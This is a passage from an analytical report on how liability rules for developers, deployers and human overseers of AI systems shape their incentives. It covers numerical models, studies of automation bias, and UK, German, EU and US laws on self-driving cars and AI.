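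The defence also depends on negligent overseers being able to pay. If the developer is careful, an inattentive overseer who has only 20 to lose expects to pay 0.8, which is less than attention costs, so the overseer doesn't watch. The victim then collects at most 20. Adding Hay and Spier's rule, under which the developer covers the shortfall, would compensate the victim but wouldn't make the overseer watch.

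### Making both parties pay in full

Holmström proposed solving the team problem with incentive schemes that do not "balance the budget", so what people pay or receive need not add up to the amount at stake. For accidents, this could mean charging both the developer and the overseer the full 100. In the example, each would then save 2.4 by taking care when the other does, so both would take care and the total cost would be 4.6. The court would not have to decide whether anyone was negligent. But it would collect 200 for a loss of 100, and it could not give all of it to the victim without making accidents profitable for the victim.

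Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes that liability payments go to the state. His main case is a collision between two driverless cars in which each owner loses $25,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each still bears half of the $50,000 total, just as if there were no liability. Under Shavell's rule, each owner bears their own loss and pays the state for the other's, so each faces the full $50,000.

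The difference affects what people buy. Suppose a $1,000 safety feature prevents an average of 0.025 accidents, which saves society $1,250. The feature is worth having, but an owner who bears only $25,000 per accident saves just $625 and does not buy it. The same is true if manufacturers are strictly liable to the people their cars injure. The manufacturers pass that cost on to owners through a charge for each mile, but owners no longer bear their own losses, so an accident still costs an owner only $25,000.

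Victims would have to rely on their own insurance for compensation, which Shavell regards as cheaper than going to court. Guerra and colleagues point out that victims would also have little reason to sue. Both owners could save money by hiding the accident, although Shavell expects driverless cars to record their crashes automatically. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls the idea too "outlandish" to appeal to lawmakers. Wagner notes that Finsinger and Pauly proposed a similar "double liability rule" in 1990, and questions whether liability law, which has compensated victims for two thousand years, could have been wrong to do so.

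Shavell says payments to the state would give the right incentives in any kind of accident, including those involving semi-autonomous cars. He is less sure they would be worth the trouble elsewhere, because people could hide other accidents more easily. When one party causes the harm and another suffers it, he thinks strict liability with a negligence defence may work tolerably well.

A developer and an overseer are often seller and buyer who can agree on how much safety to build in, whereas Shavell assumes that the parties are strangers who decide separately. Together, the developer and overseer would pay 200 for a loss of 100. They might therefore spend 1 on a feature that prevents only 0.6 of expected harm, since it would save them 1.2 in payments. Both would also gain from concealing accidents, and they would control most of the evidence.

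Risk is another problem, because few drivers could afford a second full payment. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmström's solution does not generally produce the best effort when people dislike risk. Drivers would want insurance against such payments, and an insured driver has less reason to watch the road unless the insurer can observe whether they do. Shavell's answer for driverless cars is that insurers can base premiums on mileage and risk per mile, which are easier to measure than a driver's attention.

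### The deployer and the overseer's workload

A hospital or company that uses AI often determines how well its overseers can do their job, because it chooses the machine, employs the overseers and sets the number of outputs each person has to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when several parties can reduce a risk, any of them with nothing to lose will tend to do too little. With AI agents, the supervisor who approves the last step may be liable, while whoever designed the faulty memory or retrieval component is not.

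Suppose the overseer in the example catches 60% of errors only if the workload is manageable. The deployer can save 0.5 per use by giving each overseer more to check, but even an attentive overseer will then catch only 30%. If the developer has been careful, the expected harm to others rises from 1.6 to 2.8. This increase exceeds the deployer's saving, so the total cost rises from 4.6 to 5.3.

Manufacturer residual liability would not prevent this, because the overseer is paying attention and so is not negligent, which leaves the developer to pay for the extra harm. Vicarious liability would not make the deployer pay either, because it holds an employer liable only for an employee's negligence. The deployer keeps the 0.5 unless it is liable for its own decisions.

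One solution is to extend the defence so that the developer pays unless the overseer or the deployer was negligent. A deployer that overloaded its overseers would then expect to pay 2.8 to save 0.5. Courts could probably judge workload more reliably than attention, since staff rotas and system logs show how many items each person checked and how quickly. Courts would still need evidence of how workload affects the number of errors overseers catch.

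Alternatively, the developer could charge for the extra risk. A company that supplies an AI agent can often see how many requests each user approves in an hour. If it charged 1.2 more per use for the heavier workload, the deployer would lose money by imposing it. This works like a per-mile fee, but the developer needs the data and enough bargaining power to set the fee, and a small software company selling to a large hospital group may lack both.

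A third rule would make the deployer pay for all the harm. Hay and Spier's argument for consumer liability fits a large hospital better than a motorist, because a hospital can usually pay damages and can test what it buys. They also note that employers can supervise and dismiss their staff. A hospital that paid for every error would have a reason to choose good software, keep workloads manageable and make sure its doctors checked the results. If it could not judge the software's quality, it would still have a reason to limit workloads and ensure checking, but the developer would have no reason to spend more on design.

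Uber was both developer and deployer in Tempe, and it employed the safety driver, so moving liability between those roles would not have changed its incentives. It still removed safeguards such as the second crew member. Talley cites a report that the car had one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, while Uber's earlier test vehicles had seven. Uber's managers may have underestimated the risk of a fatal crash, or expected one to cost the company less than the full loss it caused.

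## How should the rule change when overseers overtrust the machine, or the machine improves?

Manufacturer residual liability did best in the worked example partly because an attentive overseer caught 60% of the machine's errors. Many real overseers do much worse, including inexperienced radiologists shown a wrong AI suggestion. Suppose the overseer catches only 20%, and nothing else changes. The machine errs in 10% of uses, or 4% with careful design, and each uncaught error does 100 units of harm. Careful design costs 2 units per use, and attention costs 1.

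| Who takes care | Total cost if the overseer catches 60% | Total cost if the overseer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 6 | 6 |
| Overseer only | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The total cost is now lowest, at 6, when only the developer takes care. Watching the careful machine costs 1 and prevents only 0.8 of harm, so a court that enforced a duty to watch would raise the total to 6.2. Making the overseer pay for all the harm is a bigger danger, because if buyers can't judge safety, the developer then has no reason to improve the design, and the total is 9. An equal split, which failed before, now works. The developer spends 2 to save at least 2.4, and the overseer doesn't watch, because watching would save the overseer only 0.4.

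Manufacturer residual liability still works if courts adjust what they count as negligence. With q again standing for the share of errors an attentive overseer catches, and P for the machine's error rate, the Hand formula makes failing to watch careless in this example only if

1 < q × P × 100

If the machine errs in 4% of uses, watching it is worthwhile only if the overseer catches more than 25% of the errors. If the overseer catches 60%, watching is worthwhile only if the machine errs in more than about 1.7% of uses. A less capable overseer and a better machine therefore both weaken the case for a duty to watch. When watching isn't worthwhile, a court should not treat inattention as negligent, and the developer pays for all the harm.

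### When buyers overestimate the machine

Some overseers could catch most of the machine's errors but don't try, because they think it rarely makes any. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how this belief changes the best liability rule. In its model, a developer with a monopoly sells a tool that makes predictions, for instance about whether a patient has cancer. The user then decides how much effort to put into a question the tool can't answer, such as whether the patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. A wrong decision harms someone else, and the law divides liability between the user and the developer in fixed shares.

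If users know how accurate the tool is, making them fully liable is best. They will then put in the right amount of effort and pay extra for a better tool, as in Hay and Spier's argument for consumer liability.

Users who overestimate the tool make too little effort. Their overestimate also distorts the developer's choice, because the price depends on the errors buyers expect, not on those the tool makes. In the worked example, suppose the overseer can again catch 60% of errors, but believes that the careless machine errs in 1.5% of uses when the true rate is 10%, and the careful one in 0.5% when the true rate is 4%. Overseers who are fully liable then expect attention to save at most 0.9, so they never watch. They will pay only 1 more for the careful machine, which costs 2 more to make, so the developer doesn't make it. The total cost is 10, the same as with no liability.

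Now let the developer bear a share s of the liability. Careful design raises the price by (1 − s) × 1 and reduces the developer's own expected liability by s × 6. It is profitable if

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 6 > 2

which is true when s is above 20%. The total cost then falls to 6. It does not fall to 4.6, because the overseers still don't watch. Obidzinski and Oytana likewise find that, in general, no division of liability fully corrects for the bias.

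The developer can also invest too much in accuracy. Suppose buyers think an improvement prevents harm worth 8 when it prevents only 6. The developer might spend 7 on it and still make a profit. In the model, the developer invests too much if perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy, and too little if it rises more slowly. In the first case, a fully liable user pays for too much accuracy, and shifting some liability to the developer brings accuracy down towards the right level. Users then have more reason to make an effort because the tool is less accurate, but less reason because they bear less of the liability, so their effort may rise or fall.

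Shifting liability to a developer that has invested too little can make the problem worse. Users check a more accurate tool less carefully, and a developer that shares the liability pays for part of the resulting harm. It may therefore hold back improvements to keep users careful. This could not happen in the example above, because the overseers were already not watching.

The bias affects users' effort more when it is large relative to the tool's error rate, so even a small misjudgment can matter a great deal with a very reliable tool. Someone who thinks a 98% accurate tool is 99% accurate underestimates its error rate by half, while someone who thinks an 80% accurate tool is 81% accurate underestimates it by only a twentieth.

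Correcting the belief would be better than adjusting liability to allow for it, but a monopolist has little reason to tell customers that its product is worse than they think. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that a competitor might tell them. They also doubt that courts could solve the problem by setting a minimum standard of accuracy. Courts would struggle to choose the right standard or verify how much a company had invested, and a minimum would not stop a developer from investing too much.

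### When the developer chooses how much the machine does alone

A developer also decides how often its system needs human help. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), Obidzinski and Oytana assume that people pay less attention as a system becomes more autonomous, so they do more harm on the rare occasions when they have to step in. They call users who know this about themselves "sophisticated" and those who don't "naive".

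In their numerical example, a person working without a system has an effort cost of 40 and causes 10 of expected harm. A low-autonomy system leaves 60% of situations to the user, who causes 20 of expected harm each time they step in. A high-autonomy system leaves 20%, but the expected harm each time is 30. The systems cost 5 and 25 to develop. The total cost to society is 50 without a system, 41 with low autonomy and 39 with high autonomy, so it would be best if everyone had the high-autonomy system.

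A quarter of users are naive. They value the system only for the effort it saves, so they will pay at most 16 for low autonomy and 32 for high autonomy. The developer's main options are:

| Who pays for the harm | System | Price and buyers | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Low autonomy | 14, everyone | 9 |
| User | High autonomy | 32, everyone | 7 |
| Developer | Low autonomy | 16, everyone | −1 |
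| Developer | High autonomy | 32, everyone | 1 |
| Developer | High autonomy | 42, sophisticated users only | 2 |
| Developer | Low autonomy | 26, sophisticated users only | 5.5 |

If users pay for the harm, the developer chooses low autonomy. Obidzinski and Oytana calculate its profit as 11 using a price of 16, but sophisticated users who had to pay for the harm would refuse that price. If the developer pays for the harm and sells to everyone, it prefers high autonomy. This is the argument for shifting liability to the developer.

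But the developer can earn more by raising the price to 42 and losing the naive users. Obidzinski and Oytana stop there, though by their figures the developer would earn even more by selling the low-autonomy system to sophisticated users for 26. The total cost to society would then be 44.5, compared with 41 when users are liable. In this example, full developer liability leaves a quarter of people with no system and the rest with a less autonomous one.

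The general model has the same trade-off. More developer liability encourages autonomy if the developer sells to everyone, but it may also raise prices or keep the product off the market. In an extension where every user is sophisticated and can make an effort to be more attentive, full user liability is best.

These results fit level 3 cars better than level 2 cars. In the model, harm occurs only when the human has to act, and the machine never makes a mistake that the human should have caught. We can therefore learn little from the model about missed interventions, but it shows that a developer may respond to liability by changing what it sells and to whom.

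### When buyers cannot see how accurate the machine is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that users form correct expectations about AI but cannot observe how much a particular developer has invested in accuracy. For example, an engineer may ask an AI system whether a bridge design is safe. The system's answer is either based on sound information or no better than a coin toss. The engineer can pay to check the answer, but checking exposes only some unreliable answers.

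If the overseer is liable, they check when it is worthwhile and go ahead only when the benefits justify the risk. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the harm and buyers won't pay more for an investment they can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the overseer has too little reason to check, unless the risk to their reputation is enough.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a project that is worth 4 to the overseer but has a 30% chance of going wrong. If it goes wrong, other people lose 20 and the overseer loses 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of unreliable answers. Their formulas give the following total benefits, after subtracting harm and the costs of checking and investment. Reliability is the probability that an answer is based on sound information.

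| Reliability before the developer invests | Overseer liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, AI not used | 0, AI not used |
| 40% | 0.81, overseer checks | 0.60, no checking, reliability rises to 55% |
| 80% | 2.04, overseer checks | 2.19, no checking, reliability rises to 89% |
| 90% | 2.36, no checking | 2.60, no checking, reliability rises to 98% |

With these figures, overseer liability is the better rule until baseline reliability reaches about 65%, because checking is worth more than the developer's investment. Beyond that point the investment is worth more, so developer liability is better, even though a liable overseer would keep checking until reliability reached about 89%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that developer liability is always better once the baseline technology is good enough. A legislature that makes overseers liable for an immature technology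 may therefore need to change the rule later.

If buyers could observe an AI system's accuracy, overseer liability would give both parties the right incentives, so independent tests could be an alternative to making developers liable. A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. Such a promise gives the company a reason to prevent infringement, and customers can see the promise even if they can't see how much the company invests in prevention.

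### How a better machine can lead to more harm

Better technology can make things worse if it leads overseers to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues show that this can happen under developer liability, because the overseer considers only the harm to their own reputation when deciding whether to check.

In the worked example, suppose the developer pays all damages, but the overseer also loses 50 in reputation for each uncaught error. The machine errs in 4% of uses, and an attentive overseer catches 60% of the errors. Watching reduces the overseer's expected loss by 0.6 × 4% × 50 = 1.2 per use, which outweighs the effort. If the error rate falls to 3%, the reduction is only 0.9, which no longer outweighs the effort, so the overseer stops watching. Uncaught errors then rise from 1.6% of uses to 3%. The total of harm, lost reputation and attention rises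 from 3.4 to 4.5 per use, even though the machine makes a quarter fewer errors.

An overseer who also had to pay the damages would keep watching until the error rate fell to about 1.1%, when watching is no longer worth the effort. A larger improvement in the machine would also have avoided the problem, since at an error rate of 2% the total would be 3 with nobody watching. So the danger is greatest when a machine is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes enough errors to need checking.

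Better supervision can similarly weaken the developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. An overseer who catches 80% of unreliable answers prevents most of the harm the developer would have paid for, which reduces that incentive by 80%. De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may then make the machine less accurate than it should be, even allowing for the overseer's help.

They also analyse a rule under which the developer pays if the overseer checked, and the overseer pays otherwise. This resembles manufacturer residual liability with a fixed duty to check, and it can lead to too much checking. In the worked example without the cost to reputation, an overseer who could escape liability by watching would do so whenever the error rate was above 1%, though watching is worthwhile only above about 1.7%. Below 1%, the overseer would accept the liability and stop watching. The developer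 would then pay nothing and have no reason to improve the machine. Courts could avoid both problems by dropping the duty to watch when watching isn't worthwhile, but they would have to keep track of changes in the technology.

### What the models assume

All three models assume that both parties can pay for any harm they cause. Few drivers could, so liability will often give them less reason to watch the machine than the models imply. A small software company may be no more able to pay than a driver, in which case developer liability loses much of its advantage. Each model also has only one developer. Competition could change the results, for example if companies sold different systems to naive and sophisticated users.

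The parties are also assumed to know how likely harm is and how large it would be. This may be reasonable for a tool that reads one kind of scan, but it is much less reasonable for an AI agent that might tidy a calendar and then edit a company's accounts. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that the best division of liability depends on facts that vary with the algorithm and its use, such as how much users overestimate it.

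Newer papers on medical AI differ on how complicated the rule needs to be. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that anything from no liability to strict liability can be best, depending on what the records of a case can prove. Chan also warns that developers may design those records with future lawsuits in mind. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen) finds that a single level of liability can work for doctors of differing skill when a regulator cannot observe how skilled they are.

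### Does liability change how people supervise AI?

No published study appears to have tested whether real legal liability makes doctors or drivers supervise AI more carefully. The models are built on the assumption that people who pay for more of the harm will make more effort to prevent it. The closest experiments vary what people are told about their responsibility, with mixed results.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned doctors to four groups and analysed the results of 96 of them. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change the diagnosis. The groups differed in what they read about responsibility:

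| What the doctors were told | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59% | 15 points |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Doctor and AI share responsibility equally | 50% | 38 points |
| A prompt to verify and take responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 72% | 4 points |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against an effect, because with 24 doctors in each group, the true change in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a 9 percentage point fall to a 10 point rise. Equal responsibility made doctors' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen, but the difference was not statistically significant.

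The prompts worked best, but their mention of responsibility may not be the reason. According to the trial's protocol, doctors in that group also saw how confident the AI was, which could have helped them decide when to trust it. No doctor in any group faced a lawsuit or had to pay for a mistake.

For drivers, the closest evidence comes from a simulator study of training. DeGuzman (2023) reports that drivers trained in their responsibilities took fewer long glances at another task and took over sooner when a conflict might occur. Training in the system's limitations had no such benefit. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports that the benefits were greater for events the training had covered. Drivers may therefore respond to a clear explanation of their responsibilities, but the study did not vary what they would have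 to pay after a crash.

Older research on accountability is also inconsistent. In a flight simulation study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance with automation. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Wilkins cites two other studies, from 2000 and 2017, in which accountability improved performance.

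Financial incentives can affect how people use AI advice. In an experiment with medical students, *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) found that AI reduced unnecessary treatment by up to 62% under the payment scheme that best matched patients' interests, in which students lost money for overtreating. The threat of a lawsuit may influence doctors less than an immediate penalty for every unnecessary treatment, because the chance of a lawsuit is small, it would come years later, and malpractice insurance usually pays most of the damages.

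Fear of being held liable could lead doctors to agree with AI advice instead of checking it. Earlier American evidence cited by Tacconelli and colleagues suggests that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable if they reject the advice.

Court records can't yet settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had only just received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Researchers could learn more by planting errors in the software's output and comparing how often doctors catch them at hospitals whose AI suppliers agree to cover damages and at hospitals that pay damages themselves.

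## Which rules have legislators enacted or scholars proposed?

Legislators have written their clearest rules for cars that drive themselves and may ask a human to take over. They have mostly left level 2 cars, whose drivers must supervise constantly, to ordinary negligence and product liability law. The same goes for AI advisers and agents, although a new EU directive will make it easier to sue their developers. The main laws and bills are:

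| Law or bill | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Automated Vehicles Act | Protects the user from prosecution for how the car drives | Passed in 2024, largely awaiting regulations |
| Germany: Road Traffic Act | Lets the driver look away, but keeps the car's keeper liable | In force, with amendments from 2017 and 2021 |
| EU: Product Liability Directive | Makes developers strictly liable for defective software | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
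| EU: AI Liability Directive | Would have made carelessness with AI easier to prove | Withdrawn |
| EU: AI Act | Requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems | Oversight duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California: AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| US Congress: AI LEAD Act and RISE Act | Would respectively expand and limit developers' liability | Introduced in 2025 |
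| Florida: SB 1616 | Would have limited the liability of driver assistance manufacturers | Died in committee in March 2026 |

### Britain: immunity for the user

The British Act creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in the car and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature does the driving. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge commits no offence during that time through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light and kills a cyclist, prosecutors cannot charge the user with dangerous driving.

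The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user can still be prosecuted. The Act also makes it a crime to use a self-driving car that is in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when they engaged the feature. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies. Users therefore have a strong reason to check the car before handing over control, but little legal reason to watch the road afterwards.

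If the user looks up from a film and sees the car heading for a pedestrian it hasn't detected, the user commits no driving offence by doing nothing, even if braking would save the pedestrian, because the car never prompted the user to take over. Most people would brake anyway. A legal duty to react to obvious danger would close this gap, but it would also make users less sure that they could safely watch a film.

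The car can end the immunity by issuing a "transition demand", which PACTS (2024), a British road safety charity, defines as a timed demand that the user take control. The immunity lasts until the time runs out. The Act does not specify how long the user has, and a demand counts only if the car issues it in the way its authorisation requires. If the user does not respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for instance by stopping. If the car fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity for that offence.

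Every authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The law firm SHMA notes that a public register will name this company, so victims and police can identify it without first investigating who wrote the software. The government can fine the company, order it to fix a fault or withdraw the car's authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it hides safety information. It does not face the dangerous driving charge that the user escapes. The company's incentive to take care will depend on how strictly the government enforces the rules.

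No user can rely on the immunity yet. In July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that much of the Act still depended on further regulations. The permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026. But *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on safety principles, said the government had yet to consult on how it would authorise cars. The draft principles require a self-driving car to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. They do not cover the moment when the car hands control back, which the government has left to later rules.

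The Act's marketing rules do affect level 2 cars. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a car to British consumers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Tesla would presumably have to rename "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which contains one of these terms. "Autopilot" is not a restricted term, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. These rules deter developers from encouraging overtrust, but they don't require better driver-monitoring cameras.

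### Germany: the keeper pays first

German law makes it easy for an injured bystander to find someone who must pay. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the car causes, whether a human or software was driving. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. If the software was defective, the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

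Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn away from the traffic but required them to stay ready to take over. They must do so promptly when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive itself properly. German drivers therefore have a duty in some situations where a British user would have none. The courts must decide how obvious the circumstances have to be to a driver who is allowed to read emails.

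The manufacturer's incentive is less direct. If a software fault causes a collision that does €8,000 of damage, and an expert report on the software would cost €30,000 (both figures are invented), the insurer will pay the victim and not pursue the manufacturer, even if it is fairly sure the software was to blame. However, German insurers rate every car model by its claims record and charge more for models with worse records. If buyers compare premiums, a manufacturer whose software causes many small accidents will lose sales, but it won't otherwise pay for those accidents.

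An injured driver is in a weaker position than an injured bystander, because the keeper's strict liability does not protect the person operating the car. The driver has to claim from the manufacturer or someone else who was at fault.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products and expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given how people will foreseeably use it. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer would therefore find it hard to defend a dangerous design just by pointing out that users were told to stay alert.

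The claimant still has to prove a defect and a causal link, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. A broader presumption applies to complex products. A claimant who would face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

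The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a third party's act or omission, such as a failure to intervene, contributed to the harm. If a defective level 2 car hits a bystander while its driver is looking at a phone, the bystander can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer, leaving the manufacturer to try to recover part of it from the driver. In Benavides, by contrast, Florida law limited the victims to 33% of their compensatory damages from Tesla. Under the directive, a court can reduce or reject the claim if the injured person is the careless driver.

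This rule gives the developer more reason to take care than several liability does. It gives the driver less reason if manufacturers rarely pursue private motorists, although the victim can still sue the driver under national law.

The directive gives much less protection to people harmed by an AI agent at work. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses or the loss of data used for professional purposes. A small business whose agent deletes its customer records would have to rely on its contract with the developer, and such contracts often limit the developer's liability.

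Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The old rules still cover products already on the market by that date, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover most deployers, and the EU has dropped a proposed law that would have. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who alleged that a company had developed or used AI carelessly. Courts could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that its carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it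 would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for giving its radiologists too many scans to check must therefore prove the hospital's fault under national law.

### The AI Act's duties on oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by making human oversight effective. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can, among other things, understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act also specifically requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

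These duties fall on the two parties that design the overseer's job, and breaching them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A developer could supply a stop button and clear instructions, and the overseers could still miss most mistakes. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation, though a developer's breach may help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

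The duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that, for example, screen job applicants or assist judges, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. They don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

### American bills pull in both directions

Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, a developer can argue that the user should have supervised the system, and the user can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

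AB 316 therefore removes one defense but creates no new duty. Jurors could still shift the machine's share of the blame to the victim or the user, as many of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did.

Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its system works and where it fails. Neither bill appears to have become law.

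The RISE Act would give professionals a strong reason to check AI output and developers a strong reason to disclose its weaknesses. But the threat of liability would give developers no reason to lower a high error rate they had disclosed. That might be acceptable for a legal research tool, whose errors a lawyer can find, but it is harder to defend for a diagnostic tool whose errors no doctor can recognise.

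Florida's SB 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in the state senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but Electrek reports that its sponsor can reintroduce it next session. Florida already has several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so without punitive damages the company would often escape most of the cost of a crash in which the driver was also careless.

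### A minimum period after a request to take over

When control passes from machine to human, the law has to specify when responsibility passes too. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, raised this problem in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023). A UN rule used in Europe gives the driver of a level 3 car ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. No US state had adopted that period, so an American driver could not know whether they would be liable for a crash two seconds after the request.

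*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) offers a draft statute that creates a period during which the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law. While the computer is steering, it has the duty of care, and the manufacturer is responsible for any breach. The duty can return to the human if the computer prompts them to take over, or if they ignore warnings from the system that monitors their attention. In both cases, the human has ten seconds before the duty passes. Koopman also explains the idea in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*.

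This rule would stop a developer from escaping responsibility by handing control to the driver at the last moment. Even if a court had treated Autopilot's shutdown just before the Key Largo crash as a request to take over, the duty of care would have stayed with Tesla's software until after the crash. The developer would also have to build a car that can operate safely without the driver's help for ten seconds after it detects a problem.

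The proposal also covers level 2 cars, which issue few requests because the driver is meant to notice problems unaided. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, says this kind of shared driving requires two special rules: the car must monitor the driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should.

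The San Antonio crash shows how much would depend on driver monitoring under this rule. Ford's last warning came 8 seconds before the impact, too late to pass the duty to the driver. The warning 29 seconds before the impact could have passed the duty only if the driver had ignored it, and the car's camera accepted very brief glances as attention. Ford might therefore have been responsible for a crash that the NTSB attributed mainly to the driver, unless a court held that he should have known to intervene. Developers would want a monitor that a quick glance could not satisfy. Drivers would have a legal reason to heed warnings, but little reason to pay more attention than the monitor requires.

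Ten seconds is a compromise. It is much longer than drivers take on average to resume control, but Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people who have mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to regain awareness of the road. A longer period would protect more drivers, but the car would have to predict problems earlier. At 75 mph, a car travels about 335 metres in ten seconds and a kilometre in thirty.

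No fixed period can cover every case, either. Widen and Koopman point out that a car might issue a takeover request after putting the driver in a position from which nobody could recover. The end of the period should therefore mean only that the driver may be at fault, and a court would still need to ask what a reasonable driver could have done.

Developers might also respond by making their cars ask drivers to take over too often. If responsibility passes to the driver ten seconds after a request, a cautious company could program its cars to make one whenever it rains. This would irritate drivers, who might start to respond by reflex, as users of AI agents seem to do with requests for approval. Competition would discourage the worst of this, since few people would pay for a car that constantly hands the driving back.

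### Would liability discourage people from taking over?

A protected period could have a perverse effect if it ends as soon as the driver takes the wheel. Suppose a car asks for help six seconds before it would reach an obstacle. With invented figures, the chance of a crash is 90% if the driver waits and 40% if they take over after three seconds. A driver who thought only about legal liability would wait, because waiting carries no risk of liability and taking over carries a 40% risk. The details of the rule decide whether this problem arises:

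| Rule | Driver waits, and the car crashes | Driver takes over after three seconds, and the car still crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver becomes fully liable on taking over | Not liable | Liable |
| Driver cannot be at fault for the whole ten seconds | Not liable | Not liable |
| UK Act, for criminal liability | Not liable | Liable only if they then drove below the standard of a careful and competent driver |

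Protecting the driver for the whole period removes the reason to delay taking over, but it would also excuse someone who took over early and steered carelessly into a cyclist. The British rule avoids both problems. The Act does not require the driver to take over before the period ends, but a driver who does is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless their own poor driving also contributed. The court must judge that driving "in the circumstances", which would include having only three seconds to act.

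Researchers have little evidence on whether drivers think this way. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, also worried that drivers might hesitate to take control because responsibility comes with it. They ran two surveys in South Korea, one with videos and one with text, each with 250 university students. In the scenario, a self-driving car approaches a fork at 100 km/h and cannot stop. One road leads over a cliff, which would kill the driver, and pedestrians block the other. The car announces which road it will take, and the participant can let it continue or take over and choose either road.

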